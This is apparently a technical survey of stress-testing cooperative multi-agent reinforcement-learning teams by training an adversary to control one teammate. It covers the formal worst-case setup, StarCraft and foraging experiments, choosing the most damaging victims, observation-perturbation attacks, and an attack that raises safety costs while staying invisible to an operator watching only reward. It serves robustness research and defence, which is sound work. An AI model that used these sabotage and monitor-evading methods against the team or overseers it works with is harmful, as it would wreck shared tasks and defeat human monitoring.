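# Testing Cooperative Multi-Agent Teams with a Taken-Over Teammate: Learned Adversaries and Policy-Space Response Oracles

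## Cooperative teams, learned adversaries and the concepts behind the test

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn together by trial and error. Each agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and a training procedure adjusts the agents' policies (their rules for choosing actions) to increase the reward. In a cooperative team, all agents receive the same reward. One way to test such a team is to give an adversary control of one member, train the adversary to make the team fail, and measure how far the team's results drop.

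*On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues, 2020) studies a squad of five units in the strategy game StarCraft II, two Stalkers and three Zealots, fighting an identical squad that follows the game's built-in script. Five agents, one per unit, had learned to win this fight almost every time. When an adversary chose the actions of one Stalker, that Stalker left the squad at once, hid until the others were nearly dead and then walked out towards the enemy. The squad lost all 500 games, even though the other four units still followed the policies they had been winning with.

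The test concerns how low the team's result can go if one member works against it, not how likely a takeover is through a software fault or an attack. The Stalker is the taken-over teammate, and the policy that controls it is a learned adversary. The other four units are called the fixed team because their policies don't change while the adversary learns. The clean return is the team's average result when nobody is taken over, and the worst-case return is the lowest average result that any permitted adversary could force.

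### The task in symbols

Researchers usually write a cooperative task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) defines it by nine components. These include the set of agents, $\mathbb{I}$, and the set of states, $\mathbb{S}$, where a state is a full description of the situation, such as the position and health of every unit on a game map. At each step, every agent $i$ picks an action $a_i$ from its own set $\mathbb{A}_i$, and together these actions form the joint action $\mathbf{a}$. The function $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$ gives the probability that $\mathbf{a}$ changes state $s$ into $s'$. Instead of seeing the state, each agent receives a partial observation from its set $\mathbb{O}_i$, with probabilities given by $O$, and chooses its actions based on its history $h_i$ of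 past observations and actions. The reward $R(s,\mathbf{a})$ is a single number for the whole team. The horizon $\mathcal{H}$ is the number of steps in an episode, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less later rewards count.

A policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after each history, and the joint policy $\pi$ collects the policies of all agents. The team tries to maximise its expected discounted return,

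$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big].$$

A takeover replaces one agent's policy and leaves everything else alone. Write $v$ for the taken-over teammate, $\pi_{-v}$ for the fixed team and $\hat\pi_v$ for the adversary's policy. The clean return is $J(\pi_{-v}, \pi_v)$, and the worst-case return is

$$\min_{\hat\pi_v \in \hat\Pi} J(\pi_{-v}, \hat\pi_v),$$

where $\hat\Pi$ is the set of policies that the tester permits. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, prove that a most harmful adversary exists against any fixed team. Their argument is short. Since the other agents no longer change, they count as part of the environment, and the adversary faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

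That problem also belongs to an easier class than the one the team's designers had to solve. Amato explains that finding the best joint policy in a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which means it takes roughly doubly exponential effort in the worst case. The problem for a single agent with partial observations takes roughly exponential effort. The comparison is loose because the adversary's environment now includes whatever the fixed agents remember, but it suggests that attacking a team may take much less computation than training one.

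### Why trained teams lean on their partners

Most cooperative teams are trained using centralised training with decentralised execution, the dominant approach according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm may use information that no single agent will have later, such as the full state and the other agents' observations, actions and policies. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato traces the idea to work on team decisions in the 1950s and adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined it.

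Two training methods, QMIX and MAPPO, come up repeatedly. QMIX learns a value for each agent's actions and combines these values into one team value, so that the agents' individually best actions also form the best joint action. MAPPO is a multi-agent form of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much a policy changes at each update. It trains each agent's policy using a critic, a network that estimates the return from central information and is not used at execution. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) compared both with seven other algorithms, and *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) still included both.

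In standard training, an agent never meets a hostile partner. Its teammates are all learning to earn the same reward, and late in training they are mostly competent. The agents therefore see almost no histories in which an ally deserts or blocks the way on purpose, and their behaviour after such histories depends on how their networks happen to extrapolate. The value estimates are also largely untrained on such cases. QMIX's team value assumes that every agent will choose its best action, and Lin and colleagues point out that it predicts the return poorly once one agent does something else.

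The agents may also come to treat an ally's movements as a cue. Li and colleagues describe a StarCraft fight of four against three in which the taken-over unit walked down the map. Two of its allies followed it out of the battle, leaving the last one to face three enemies alone. Phan, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Learning and Testing Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, worked with a simulated factory and attributed such failures to agents overfitting their behaviour to particular teammates. The problem seems to extend beyond a few early experiments. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran more than 82,620 experiments and found that policies tuned for cooperation are often not robust to real-world uncertainties.

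Not all of this dependence is a defect, since relying on a partner is often the way to the highest reward. Papoudakis and colleagues include a small matrix game, the climbing game, in which two players who coordinate perfectly earn 11 each round. If either of them alone slips to the wrong neighbouring action, both get −30, so a pair that wants the 11 has to accept that risk.

### Best responses and equilibria in a two-by-two game

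Game theory addresses how much a team should trust its partner, and a table with four entries is enough to introduce the terms. Suppose a robot carries a load down one of two corridors while its teammate waits in one of them. The left corridor is short but too narrow to pass anyone, while the right one is longer and a little wider. Each entry in the table is the team's return for one combination of corridors.

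| | Teammate waits left | Teammate waits right |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier goes left | 0 | 8 |
| Carrier goes right | 6 | 2 |

A best response is a choice that does as well as possible against a given choice by the other player. With a cooperative teammate, the best plan is for the carrier to go left and the teammate to wait on the right. Each choice is a best response to the other, and the team earns 8.

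Suppose an adversary takes over the teammate and counts every point the team earns as a point lost. The two payoffs in each cell then add up to zero, so this is a zero-sum game. If the carrier always goes left, the adversary's best response is to wait left, and the return falls to 0. So the plan with the highest clean return has the lowest worst-case return. A carrier that always goes right earns 6 with a loyal teammate and never less than 2. The maximin rule is to pick the option with the best worst-case return, which is the right corridor among the carrier's two fixed choices.

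The carrier can guarantee a higher expected return by choosing its corridor at random. A mixed strategy is a random draw between the options with set probabilities. If the carrier goes left with probability $p$, its expected return is $6(1-p)$ when the adversary waits left and $8p + 2(1-p)$ when it waits right. Both equal 4 at $p = 1/3$. If the adversary waits left half of the time, the carrier's expected return is also 4 whichever corridor it takes. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and each side's equilibrium strategy is a maximin strategy.

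No pair of fixed choices in this table is stable in that way, because one player can always gain by switching. Li and colleagues make the same point about full-size tasks. An ordinary Dec-POMDP always has an optimal deterministic joint policy, but a team that has to withstand an adversary may need to randomise. But the mixture that provides the guarantee still earns only 4 with a loyal teammate who cannot see the draw, half of what the trusting plan earns.

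The takeover test looks for the adversary's best response to the team's existing policy. StarCraft has far too many possible policies to list in a payoff table, so testers have to search for the best response with reinforcement learning, which usually finds only an approximate one. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) extend this search to both the team and the adversary by building a small payoff table from trained policies and repeatedly adding new best responses to it. Few published studies apply PSRO to a taken-over teammate.

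### The test environments

Most of the experiments use a few simulated tasks. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a set of small battles like the one above. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what lies within a fixed radius, and the team fights an army controlled by the game's script. The attack action accepts only enemies as targets, so a taken-over unit cannot shoot its own side and has to harm the team in other ways.

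In Level-Based Foraging, agents on a grid collect food. Every agent and food item has a level, and a group can lift an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level. In Predator-Prey, three predators chase a faster prey. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes tests on a harder variant, which gives a reward only when two predators catch the prey at the same time. In Traffic Junction, cars that can see only a very short distance exchange messages to avoid collisions on a grid of crossing roads. In Overcooked, two cooks in a cramped kitchen fetch ingredients, cook soup and serve it for a joint score.

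### From hostile opponents to hostile teammates

The method was first used against opponents rather than teammates. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) took simulated robots that had learned two-player contests by playing against older versions of their opponents. It froze one robot, the victim, and trained a new opponent against it. Freezing the victim turns the two-player game into a single-player one, and the same step later made the problem of the taken-over teammate tractable. The attacker could play against the victim as often as it liked but had no access to the victim's network weights. It was rewarded only for winning and trained with PPO for 20 million timesteps, compared with between 680 million and 1,360 million for the victims.

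In one of the contests, a runner tries to get past a blocker. An ordinary trained blocker won 47% of its games against the runner, while the adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary's position from the runner. The runner then won 99% of its games against the adversary, although it did worse than before against the ordinary blocker. A blocker that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to bring the runner down, and the adversary had found particular postures that disrupted the runner's network.

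Further training against this adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%, but it also made the runner much worse against the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents reduced this loss but did not remove it. A new adversary, trained against the retrained runner, then won at least as often as the first one had, this time by tripping the runner. This suggests that one round of adversarial training may not be enough to fix a policy. Gleave and colleagues suggested trying a growing pool of opponents next. They also described the attack as a lower bound on exploitability, which here means the harm that a worst-case opponent could do. Finding a successful adversary proves that the victim is at least that weak, but failing to find one does little to show that the victim is robust.

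They deliberately left out cooperative tasks, arguing that in a collaborative setting such as driving, even an optimal policy may be exploitable. The corridor example supports this, because the carrier can guarantee at most 4 with a hostile teammate but can earn 8 with a loyal one. A runner that falls over when it sees a prone opponent clearly has a fault, but when a team earns less after one member turns hostile, the size of the drop alone does not show whether the team has a fault or whether any policy would have lost as much.

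Two groups nevertheless applied the idea to teams in 2020. Lin and colleagues, who as far as they knew were the first to study cooperative teams under attack, trained an adversary against a fixed StarCraft team. Phan and colleagues trained teams and adversaries together and proposed keeping the adversaries as a test suite for other systems. They also warned that, as in software engineering, a system that passes every test may still be faulty.

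## Deciding who is taken over and what the adversary can do

A worst-case return is meaningful only for a given set $\hat\Pi$ of policies that the tester permits. Granting the adversary more powers can lower this return but can't raise it, because the minimum then covers a larger set containing the original. A team that does well against an adversary that can alter ten actions per game may still fail against one that controls every action. Two worst-case returns for the same team are directly comparable only if the adversaries had the same powers, or if one had all the powers of the other and more.

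### Types and replaced actions

Li and colleagues use a compact notation for who is hostile. At the start of an episode, each agent $i$ receives a type $\theta_i$, which is 0 for a cooperative agent and 1 for an agent under the adversary's control. The types of all $N$ agents form a vector $\theta$. In a team of four, $\theta = (0,0,1,0)$ hands the third agent to the adversary. Every agent still draws an action $a_i$ from its trained policy, but the environment receives a possibly different action $\bar a_i$:

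$$\bar a_i = \begin{cases} a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid h_i) & \text{if } \theta_i = 0,\\ \hat a_i \sim \hat\pi_i(\cdot \mid h_i, \theta) & \text{if } \theta_i = 1.\end{cases}$$

Written as one probability for the whole team, this becomes

$$\mathcal{P}^{\alpha}(\bar{\mathbf a} \mid \mathbf a, \hat\pi, \theta) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\theta_i\, \hat\pi_i(\bar a_i \mid h_i, \theta) + (1-\theta_i)\, \delta(\bar a_i - a_i)\Big],$$

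where $\delta$ puts all the probability on the agent's own action. The reward and the next state depend on $\bar{\mathbf a}$, the actions that the agents actually carry out.

If $\theta$ is all zeros, the problem is the ordinary Dec-POMDP. If $\theta$ is all ones, every agent may be hostile. Li and colleagues place two earlier training methods, M3DDPG and ROMAX, in this second case and argue that it makes teams overly cautious, since an adversary is unlikely to take over every agent. If the adversary had full control of the agents' actions, the all-ones case would also be useless as a test, because the trained policies $\pi_i$ would drop out of the formula and every team would get the same score. M3DDPG avoids this by allowing only small changes to the actions.

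Between these extremes, the tester has to choose how many agents are hostile. Li and colleagues allow one hostile agent per episode and keep the types fixed throughout it. They mention several hostile agents, intermittent attacks and more than two types as extensions. Much the same group later trained adversaries in Battle, a simulated fight between two large armies, in *Vulnerable Agent Identification in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026). With 144 agents and randomly chosen victims, the return fell from about 731 with 18 hostile agents to 250 with 36 and to −1,809 with 72. Each takeover also removes a helper from the team, so the fall reflects both lost help and active harm.

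With several hostile agents, it also matters whether they can coordinate. In the formula above, each of them knows $\theta$, and so knows which other agents are hostile, but acts only on its own history. Letting them pool their observations makes the test harsher.

### Known, drawn by chance or picked by the adversary

Suppose a team of four has a clean return of 20, and its worst-case return is 12, 14, 13 or 3 when the adversary takes over agent 1, 2, 3 or 4, respectively. If the tester always hands over agent 1, the result is 12. If the tester picks the agent uniformly at random, the average is 10.5. If the adversary picks, it takes agent 4 and the result is 3.

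A tester could also include episodes without a takeover. If one episode in ten has a takeover, the average return is $0.9 \times 20 + 0.1 \times 10.5 = 19.05$, which looks harmless even though the team collapses whenever agent 4 is taken over. Such an average is a poor way to look for weak points, but it is useful for estimating expected losses if someone can justify the probabilities.

Both versions appear in the 2023 paper by Li and colleagues. Their threat model lets the attacker select $\theta$. The goal that they attribute to earlier robust training methods instead averages over a prior distribution of types, with the worst adversary for each type inside the average:

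$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta)}\Big[\min_{\hat\pi} V_\theta(s)\Big],$$

where $V_\theta(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the types are $\theta$. A team trained for this average may accept a disaster with one agent in exchange for small gains with the others. Li and colleagues criticise this goal, and their own definition of a robust team replaces the prior $p(\theta)$ with $p(\theta \mid H)$, what an agent believes about the types after the history $H$ that it has seen.

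The tester also chooses whether the loyal agents know who is hostile. A team that knows can stop relying on the hostile agent, so the best such team does at least as well as the best team that doesn't know. Policies that don't take $\theta$ as an input can't use this knowledge even if the tester has it, though they may still react to what they see. The section on training against one adversary covers defences built on beliefs about who is hostile.

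### How much control, and for what purpose

Full control of an agent's actions is the simplest choice and the harshest. One way to weaken it is to mix the adversary's policy with the trained one. In the work on large teams, Li and colleagues do this with a number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, so that a hostile agent follows

$$\epsilon\,\hat\pi_i + (1-\epsilon)\,\pi_i.$$

At each step, the adversary's action takes effect with probability $\epsilon$. One test used Taxi, a task in which taxis spread out over a city to match demand, with 25 of 50 taxis hostile. When a learned selection method chose the hostile taxis, the return fell from 453 at $\epsilon = 0.3$ to 407, 352 and then 300 at full control. With randomly chosen taxis, the returns at the same values of $\epsilon$ were 484, 461, 449 and 503.

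If the victims are the same, that last number can't be the true worst case, because an adversary with full control could always imitate one with partial control. The increase probably comes from the random choice of taxis or from an adversary that had not learned its task well. Measured returns therefore may not follow the ordering that holds for exact worst cases, and a small difference between two levels of control isn't reliable evidence about the team.

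A tester can also limit how many actions the adversary alters, so that it has to decide when to strike and track how many alterations it has left. An adversary that controls only messages can mislead its teammates but can't desert them or block a corridor, so the harm it can do depends on how much they act on its messages, and it can't harm a team that ignores them. A later section describes a message attack in detail.

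The usual goal is the lowest team return, but it isn't the only reasonable one. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied teams whose agents have safety costs as well as a shared reward. Their adversary tries to raise the team's total safety cost while the reward stays within a set tolerance of its clean value:

$$\max\ J_C(\text{attacked team}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_R(\text{attacked team}) \ge J_R(\text{clean team}) - \eta_R.$$

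Here $J_C$ is the expected safety cost, $J_R$ the expected reward and $\eta_R$ the tolerated loss. An operator who monitors only the reward might not notice such an attack. An adversary trained to minimise the reward might never find it, because the behaviour that reduces the reward most can be quite different from the most dangerous behaviour.

Zhu and colleagues make small, bounded changes to what the compromised agents observe but leave their policies in place. They pick these agents at random so that a lucky choice of victim doesn't inflate the attack's results. Random selection makes sense for comparing attack methods, but it is less informative about the worst case for a particular team.

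### What the adversary sees

In the type formulation, the adversary sees the hostile agent's history and $\theta$. The adversaries in Battle and Taxi see their own local state, the reward and a summary of what all agents are doing. Zhu and colleagues give their adversary the global state and the victims' algorithms. Extra information can't weaken the best attack, because the adversary can always ignore it.

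Whether the adversary knows the action the team is about to take changes the structure of the problem. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) considers a team with a central planner. The planner announces a joint action, and a hidden group of agents, the same in every episode, may replace its own part before the team acts. The planner sees the state and the reward but never learns which agents are hostile or what they did. An insider sees the announced action before choosing its replacement. A blind attacker may know the probabilities with which the planner draws its actions, but it doesn't see which action is drawn.

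Sun and Wang give an example with a single step. A loyal agent and a hostile agent each choose 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the loyal agent flips a fair coin to choose. A blind attacker matches the coin half of the time, whatever it does, so the team earns 1/2 on average. An insider sees the result of the flip and copies it, so the team always earns 0.

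The difference lies in the position of the minimum. If the team plans action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and $r(a,u)$ is the reward after replacement $u$, the two worst cases are

$$\text{insider: } \sum_a \pi(a)\,\min_u r(a,u), \qquad \text{blind: } \min_u \sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a,u).$$

An insider can choose a different replacement for each planned action, while a blind attacker must make one choice, possibly a random one, for all of them. In the theory of robust decision problems, the insider's version is called $(s,a)$-rectangular because the adversary chooses separately for each state-action pair. The blind version is called $s$-rectangular because the adversary chooses once per state.

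Sun and Wang prove that a team facing an insider always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, while a team facing a blind attacker may have to randomise. In the corridor game from the previous section, a carrier that goes left with probability 1/3 guarantees an average of 4 against a blind attacker. Against an insider, who waits in whichever corridor hurts the team more, the same carrier earns 0 on the left and 2 on the right, or 4/3 on average. It would do better to go right every time and earn 2.

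Sun and Wang's planner controls all agents and sees the full state, so their theorems don't carry over directly to teams whose agents act on separate observations. Whether the adversary knows its teammates' current actions still matters in those teams. Li and colleagues assume that loyal and hostile agents act simultaneously, so the adversary can't see which actions its teammates have just drawn. If the agents announce their plans first, the adversary becomes an insider. The two cases coincide if the policies are deterministic and the adversary sees everything its teammates see, because it can then learn to predict their actions. Testers often switch off an agent's randomness for evaluation, which may unintentionally give the adversary an insider's knowledge.

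### A fixed team or one that keeps learning

A team with fixed policies still reacts to the adversary, because those policies choose actions based on past observations. The test measures that one team, and the adversary can practise against it for as long as the tester allows.

If the team keeps learning during the attack, the result also depends on the learning algorithm and on what the adversary has revealed so far. Sun and Wang demonstrate the difficulty with two possible worlds, in both of which a loyal agent chooses $x$ and a hostile one chooses $u$. The team earns 1 in world 0 unless $u = 1$ and $x = 1$, and in world 1 unless $u = 1$ and $x = 0$. Choosing $x = 0$ therefore guarantees the reward in world 0, and choosing $x = 1$ guarantees it in world 1.

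If the hostile agent always plays $u = 0$, the team earns 1 in every episode of either world and can't find out which world it is in. Any choice that is safe in one world is vulnerable to attack in the other, so over $K$ episodes the team's shortfall in guaranteed return, summed over the two worlds, is exactly $K$. The shortfall is therefore at least $K/2$ in at least one world, even though the team never loses a point.

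The same argument applies to judging a team from records of past failures. If the faulty agents in those records behaved mildly, the records may contain no information about the worst case. The tester therefore has to search for the damaging behaviour.

### Finding the most damaging agents

When the adversary picks its victims, the search has two levels. In their work on large teams, Li and colleagues write the problem as

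$$\min_{\mathcal{K} \subseteq \mathcal{N},\ |\mathcal{K}| = k}\ \min_{\hat\pi}\ J(\hat\pi, \pi),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the team and $\mathcal{K}$ a group of $k$ victims. The inner problem is to train the best adversary for a given group and the outer one is to find the worst group. There are more than $10^{139}$ ways to choose 100 agents out of 1,000, and each would need its own training run.

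Li and colleagues prove that the outer problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the team. Their proof starts from maximum coverage, a standard hard problem in which the goal is to choose $k$ sets from a collection so that together they contain as many elements as possible. In their construction, each agent is responsible for one set of elements, and taking over an agent disables every element in its set. The return is the number of elements still working. Finding the $k$ most damaging agents is then the same as finding the $k$ sets with the largest coverage.

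Ranking agents by the damage each would cause alone can miss the most damaging pair. Suppose agent A is responsible for elements 1, 2, 3 and 4, agent B for 1, 2 and 5, and agent C for 3, 4 and 6. Taking over A does the most damage of any single agent. But taking over A and either of the others disables only five elements, while taking over B and C disables all six.

To avoid training an adversary for every group, Li and colleagues estimate the damage from games without any attack. They record 100 runs of the trained team and learn $Q_i$, the value of each action for agent $i$ when everyone cooperates. They then learn a second, pessimistic value function $V_i$ whose update subtracts a penalty from the usual one:

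$$V_i \leftarrow \text{(ordinary update)} - (\epsilon_i + \xi + \epsilon_i \xi)\,\lVert Q_i \rVert_q.$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the adversary's degree of control over agent $i$, $\xi$ is the average degree of control over the whole team, and $\lVert Q_i \rVert_q$ measures the size of the action values. The penalty has terms for the takeover of the agent itself, the takeover of its teammates, and the interaction of the two. The selection starts with an empty group and adds one agent at a time. A greedy version adds the agent that lowers the team's average $V_i$ the most. Another version uses reinforcement learning to take later additions into account, which should help in cases like that of B and C. The method trains an actual adversary only after the group is complete.

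Li and colleagues compared these two versions with five other ways of choosing victims, including random choice and picking the agents with the most neighbours. They tested six settings each in Battle, Taxi and Vicsek, a rule-based model of a flock. One of their two versions did the most damage in 17 of the 18 settings. With 36 hostile taxis out of 50, the return was 617 for random victims and 366 for those chosen by reinforcement learning, where a lower return means more damage. In Battle with 8 hostile agents out of 64, the returns were much closer, at 298 and 282, and the result for random choice varied by about 77 between runs. The exception was the setting with 16 hostile taxis out of 100, where the return was 187 for the reinforcement-learning version and 172 for random choice. The advantage seems real overall but varies widely between settings, and each figure is based on five random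 seeds.

The claim that the method preserves the exact optimum needs some caution, because the derivation treats the action values from cooperative play as fixed. Hostile agents change how a game develops, and so change what each action is worth. The experiments give better evidence for the method. The estimated damage correlated with the damage that trained adversaries actually did, at 0.97 in Battle and 0.91 in Taxi. The estimates also make sense, since the most damaging agents in Battle stood on the side facing the enemy, and those in Taxi were near the centre, where most ride requests occur.

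For a small team, a tester can train an adversary for each possible victim or pair of victims and compare the results, so none of the above is necessary. A team of four has four possible single victims and six possible pairs.

### A specification for a team of four

In this example, four agents trained with MAPPO collect food in Level-Based Foraging. They sample their actions from their policies and exchange no messages. A complete specification could look like this.

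| Choice | Setting |
|---|---|
| Number of hostile agents | One, for the whole episode |
| Possible types | $(1,0,0,0)$, $(0,1,0,0)$, $(0,0,1,0)$, $(0,0,0,1)$ |
| Who picks the victim | The adversary; the loyal agents receive no information about $\theta$ |
| Control | Every action of the hostile agent, within the moves that the game allows |
| What the adversary sees while acting | The hostile agent's own observations and past actions, and $\theta$ |
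| Knowledge of the team's current actions | None before it acts (blind) |
| Access to the team | Unlimited practice games, no network weights |
| The other three agents | Fixed policies, with the same randomness as in normal use |
| Goal | Lowest expected discounted team return |

The quantity that the tester wants is

$$\min_{v \in \{1,2,3,4\}}\ \min_{\hat\pi_v}\ J(\pi_{-v}, \hat\pi_v).$$

To estimate the worst case, the tester trains a separate adversary for each of the four positions, repeats each run with several random seeds, and reports all four returns next to the clean return. The lowest of the four is the estimate, and apart from sampling error it can't be lower than the true worst-case return.

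## Training an adversary against a fixed team

A tester estimates the worst case for each of the four foragers by training a policy for the hostile agent with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the negative of the team's reward. The result is easy to misread because a team that loses a member usually earns less even if that member does nothing hostile, and because training may not find the most damaging policy.

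### The team as part of the environment

Suppose the carrier in the corridor game goes left with a fixed probability of 2/3. A hostile teammate then only has to compare two averages. If it waits left, the team earns $0 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 6 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 2$ on average. If it waits right, the team earns $8 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 2 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 6$. So the best attack is to wait left.

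In a longer task, the same averaging applies at every step. Let $\mathbf{a}_{-v}$ be the actions of the fixed team and $h_{-v}$ their histories. When the hostile agent takes action $a_v$ in state $s$, the next state is $s'$ with probability

$$T_v(s' \mid s, h_{-v}, a_v) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-v}} \pi_{-v}(\mathbf{a}_{-v} \mid h_{-v})\; T\big(s, (a_v, \mathbf{a}_{-v}), s'\big),$$

and the adversary's reward is $-R$, averaged over the team's actions in the same way. The policies $\pi_{-v}$ don't change, so $T_v$ doesn't either, and the adversary faces a single-agent problem. Lin and colleagues wrote down this reduction for a team. More recently, *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used it for attacks on a trained agent that no longer learns. With several hostile agents, the result is a smaller team problem. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025),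 in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if everyone outside one party follows a fixed policy, the transitions depend only on that party's joint policy.

The state of the adversary's environment includes the state of the game and the histories that the other agents remember. The adversary observes only part of this, so a policy with memory may do more damage than one that reacts only to the current observation.

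In a task with finitely many steps, actions and observations, a worst adversary exists because the hostile agent has finitely many deterministic policies, and at least one of them gives the lowest return. Randomising can't lower the return further, because a random policy's return against a fixed team is an average of the returns of deterministic policies. But a tester can't try them all. With ten possible observations, five actions and three steps, there are 1,110 observation histories and $5^{1110}$ deterministic policies, a number with 776 digits.

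Gleave and colleagues also point out that even an attacker that knows the rules of the game doesn't know $T_v$, because it can't read the victim's network. The attacker therefore has to learn by playing, as reinforcement learning does.

### The procedure

1. **Freeze the team.** The tester stops all updates to the team's networks, keeps the randomness of their actions as in normal use, and measures the clean return over several hundred episodes.
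2. **Choose the agent.** The tester picks the agent $v$ to hand over and measures what the team earns when $v$ is absent, stands idle or acts at random. These returns are the removal baseline.
3. **Train the adversary.** A new policy controls $v$ and receives $-R$ at each step. Any standard algorithm will do, such as PPO or the deep Q-network (DQN) that Lin and colleagues used, which learns a value for every action.
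4. **Repeat.** The tester runs the training again with other random seeds and for every other agent that the specification lets the adversary choose. Four agents and five seeds make 20 runs.
5. **Evaluate.** For each agent, the tester picks the adversary with the lowest return and measures it again on new episodes.

The new episodes in the last step matter because picking the lowest of several noisy averages favours runs that came out low by chance. Suppose five adversaries all have a true return of 10, and the tester estimates each return with a standard error of 0.5. The lowest of the five averages will be about 9.4.

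Teams also fail without an adversary, so the clean return needs some care too. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026), in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, look for starting positions from which undisturbed agents fail to cooperate. They count an episode as a failure if its return falls below a threshold based on ordinary validation episodes, such as $\mu - 2\sigma$, where $\mu$ is the mean return and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. If a team averages 20 with a standard deviation of 3, the threshold is 14. The tester can then report how often the team falls below 14 with and without the adversary, which shows whether a lower average comes from many mediocre games or a few very bad ones.

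### How much damage needs no learning

In their StarCraft experiment, Lin and colleagues also compared the learned adversary with several simpler ways of misusing the same Stalker in a squad trained with QMIX. The simplest method chose one of the Stalker's available actions at random. Another chose the action with the lowest value according to the Stalker's own network. A third put each available action through QMIX's mixing network and chose the one with the lowest value for the whole team. They ran each method for 500 games.

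| How the Stalker's actions were chosen | Average return | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trained policy | 20.00 | 99.80% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.40% |
| Lowest joint value | 10.58 | 1.41% |
| Lowest individual Q-value | 10.52 | 1.00% |
| Learned policy | 9.39 | 0% |
| Learned policy with a penalty | 9.35 | 0% |

The random Stalker cut the squad's return by 8.90, about 84% of the 10.61 cut by the learned policy, and the squad won only 17 of its 500 games. With so few wins left to lose, a skilful adversary can hardly lower the win rate further than a clumsy one does. The return is a better measure here because the squad collects reward for damaging enemies even in battles it loses.

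The two methods based on low Q-values are poorly suited to finding a long plan to do harm. A Q-value estimates the return if the agent takes one action now and its best actions afterwards, so the lowest value identifies only the most harmful single action by an agent that then goes back to cooperating. Both methods made the Stalker walk out of the enemy's sight and stay hidden, even after the rest of the squad was dead. This is close to removing it from the battle, and it left the squad with a return of about 10.5. The learned policy, which came out of hiding late in the battle and sometimes lured allies along, lowered the return by only about 1.1 more than hiding did.

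In the abstract of the same paper, the win rate falls from 98.9% to 0% and the return from 20 to 9.4. These figures come from a different attack, in which the Stalker keeps its own policy but receives false observations. The adversary first trains a policy to pick a harmful action, then alters the Stalker's observation just enough for the Stalker's own network to choose that action. The penalty in the last row of the table was designed for this attack and steers the learned policy towards actions that are easier to induce. Altering the observations lowered the return by 10.62, almost as much as the 10.65 from controlling the actions directly with the same policy, but it required access to the Stalker's network, which direct control did not. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) lists the paper among attacks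 on observations.

### Rewarding the adversary for swaying its teammates

An adversary that only receives the negated reward may settle for desertion, which is easy to learn and already does a lot of damage. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, tried to push it further with a second reward for changing what the other agents do. At step $t$, their adversary receives

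$$r_t^{\text{AMI}} = r_t^{\alpha} + \lambda I_t,$$

where $r_t^{\alpha}$ rewards the team's failure, $I_t$ measures influence over the other agents, and $\lambda$ sets how much influence counts.

An obvious measure of influence is mutual information, which is high when the adversary's action says a lot about a teammate's next action. For an adversary's action $a^\alpha$ and a teammate's predicted next action $\hat a$, it splits into two terms:

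$$I(a^\alpha; \hat a) = H(\hat a) - H(\hat a \mid a^\alpha).$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and all the terms take the current state and the other agents' current actions as given. The adversary can make $H(\hat a \mid a^\alpha)$ small without influencing anyone, by matching its actions to what the teammate was going to do anyway. Li and colleagues call this term majority influence and drop it. In their tests, rewarding the full mutual information often produced a weaker attack than not rewarding influence.

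The remaining term, $H(\hat a)$, rewards the adversary for making its teammates unpredictable, but unpredictable behaviour isn't necessarily harmful. So Li and colleagues replaced it with a reward for moving each teammate towards a particular bad action. A second reinforcement-learning agent, the targeted adversarial oracle, proposes these actions. It sees the full state and learns which combinations of proposals make the team fail. A separate network predicts the teammates' next actions, averaged over the actions the adversary might take. When actions are discrete, the reward $I_t$ is minus the total distance between these predictions and the proposed actions.

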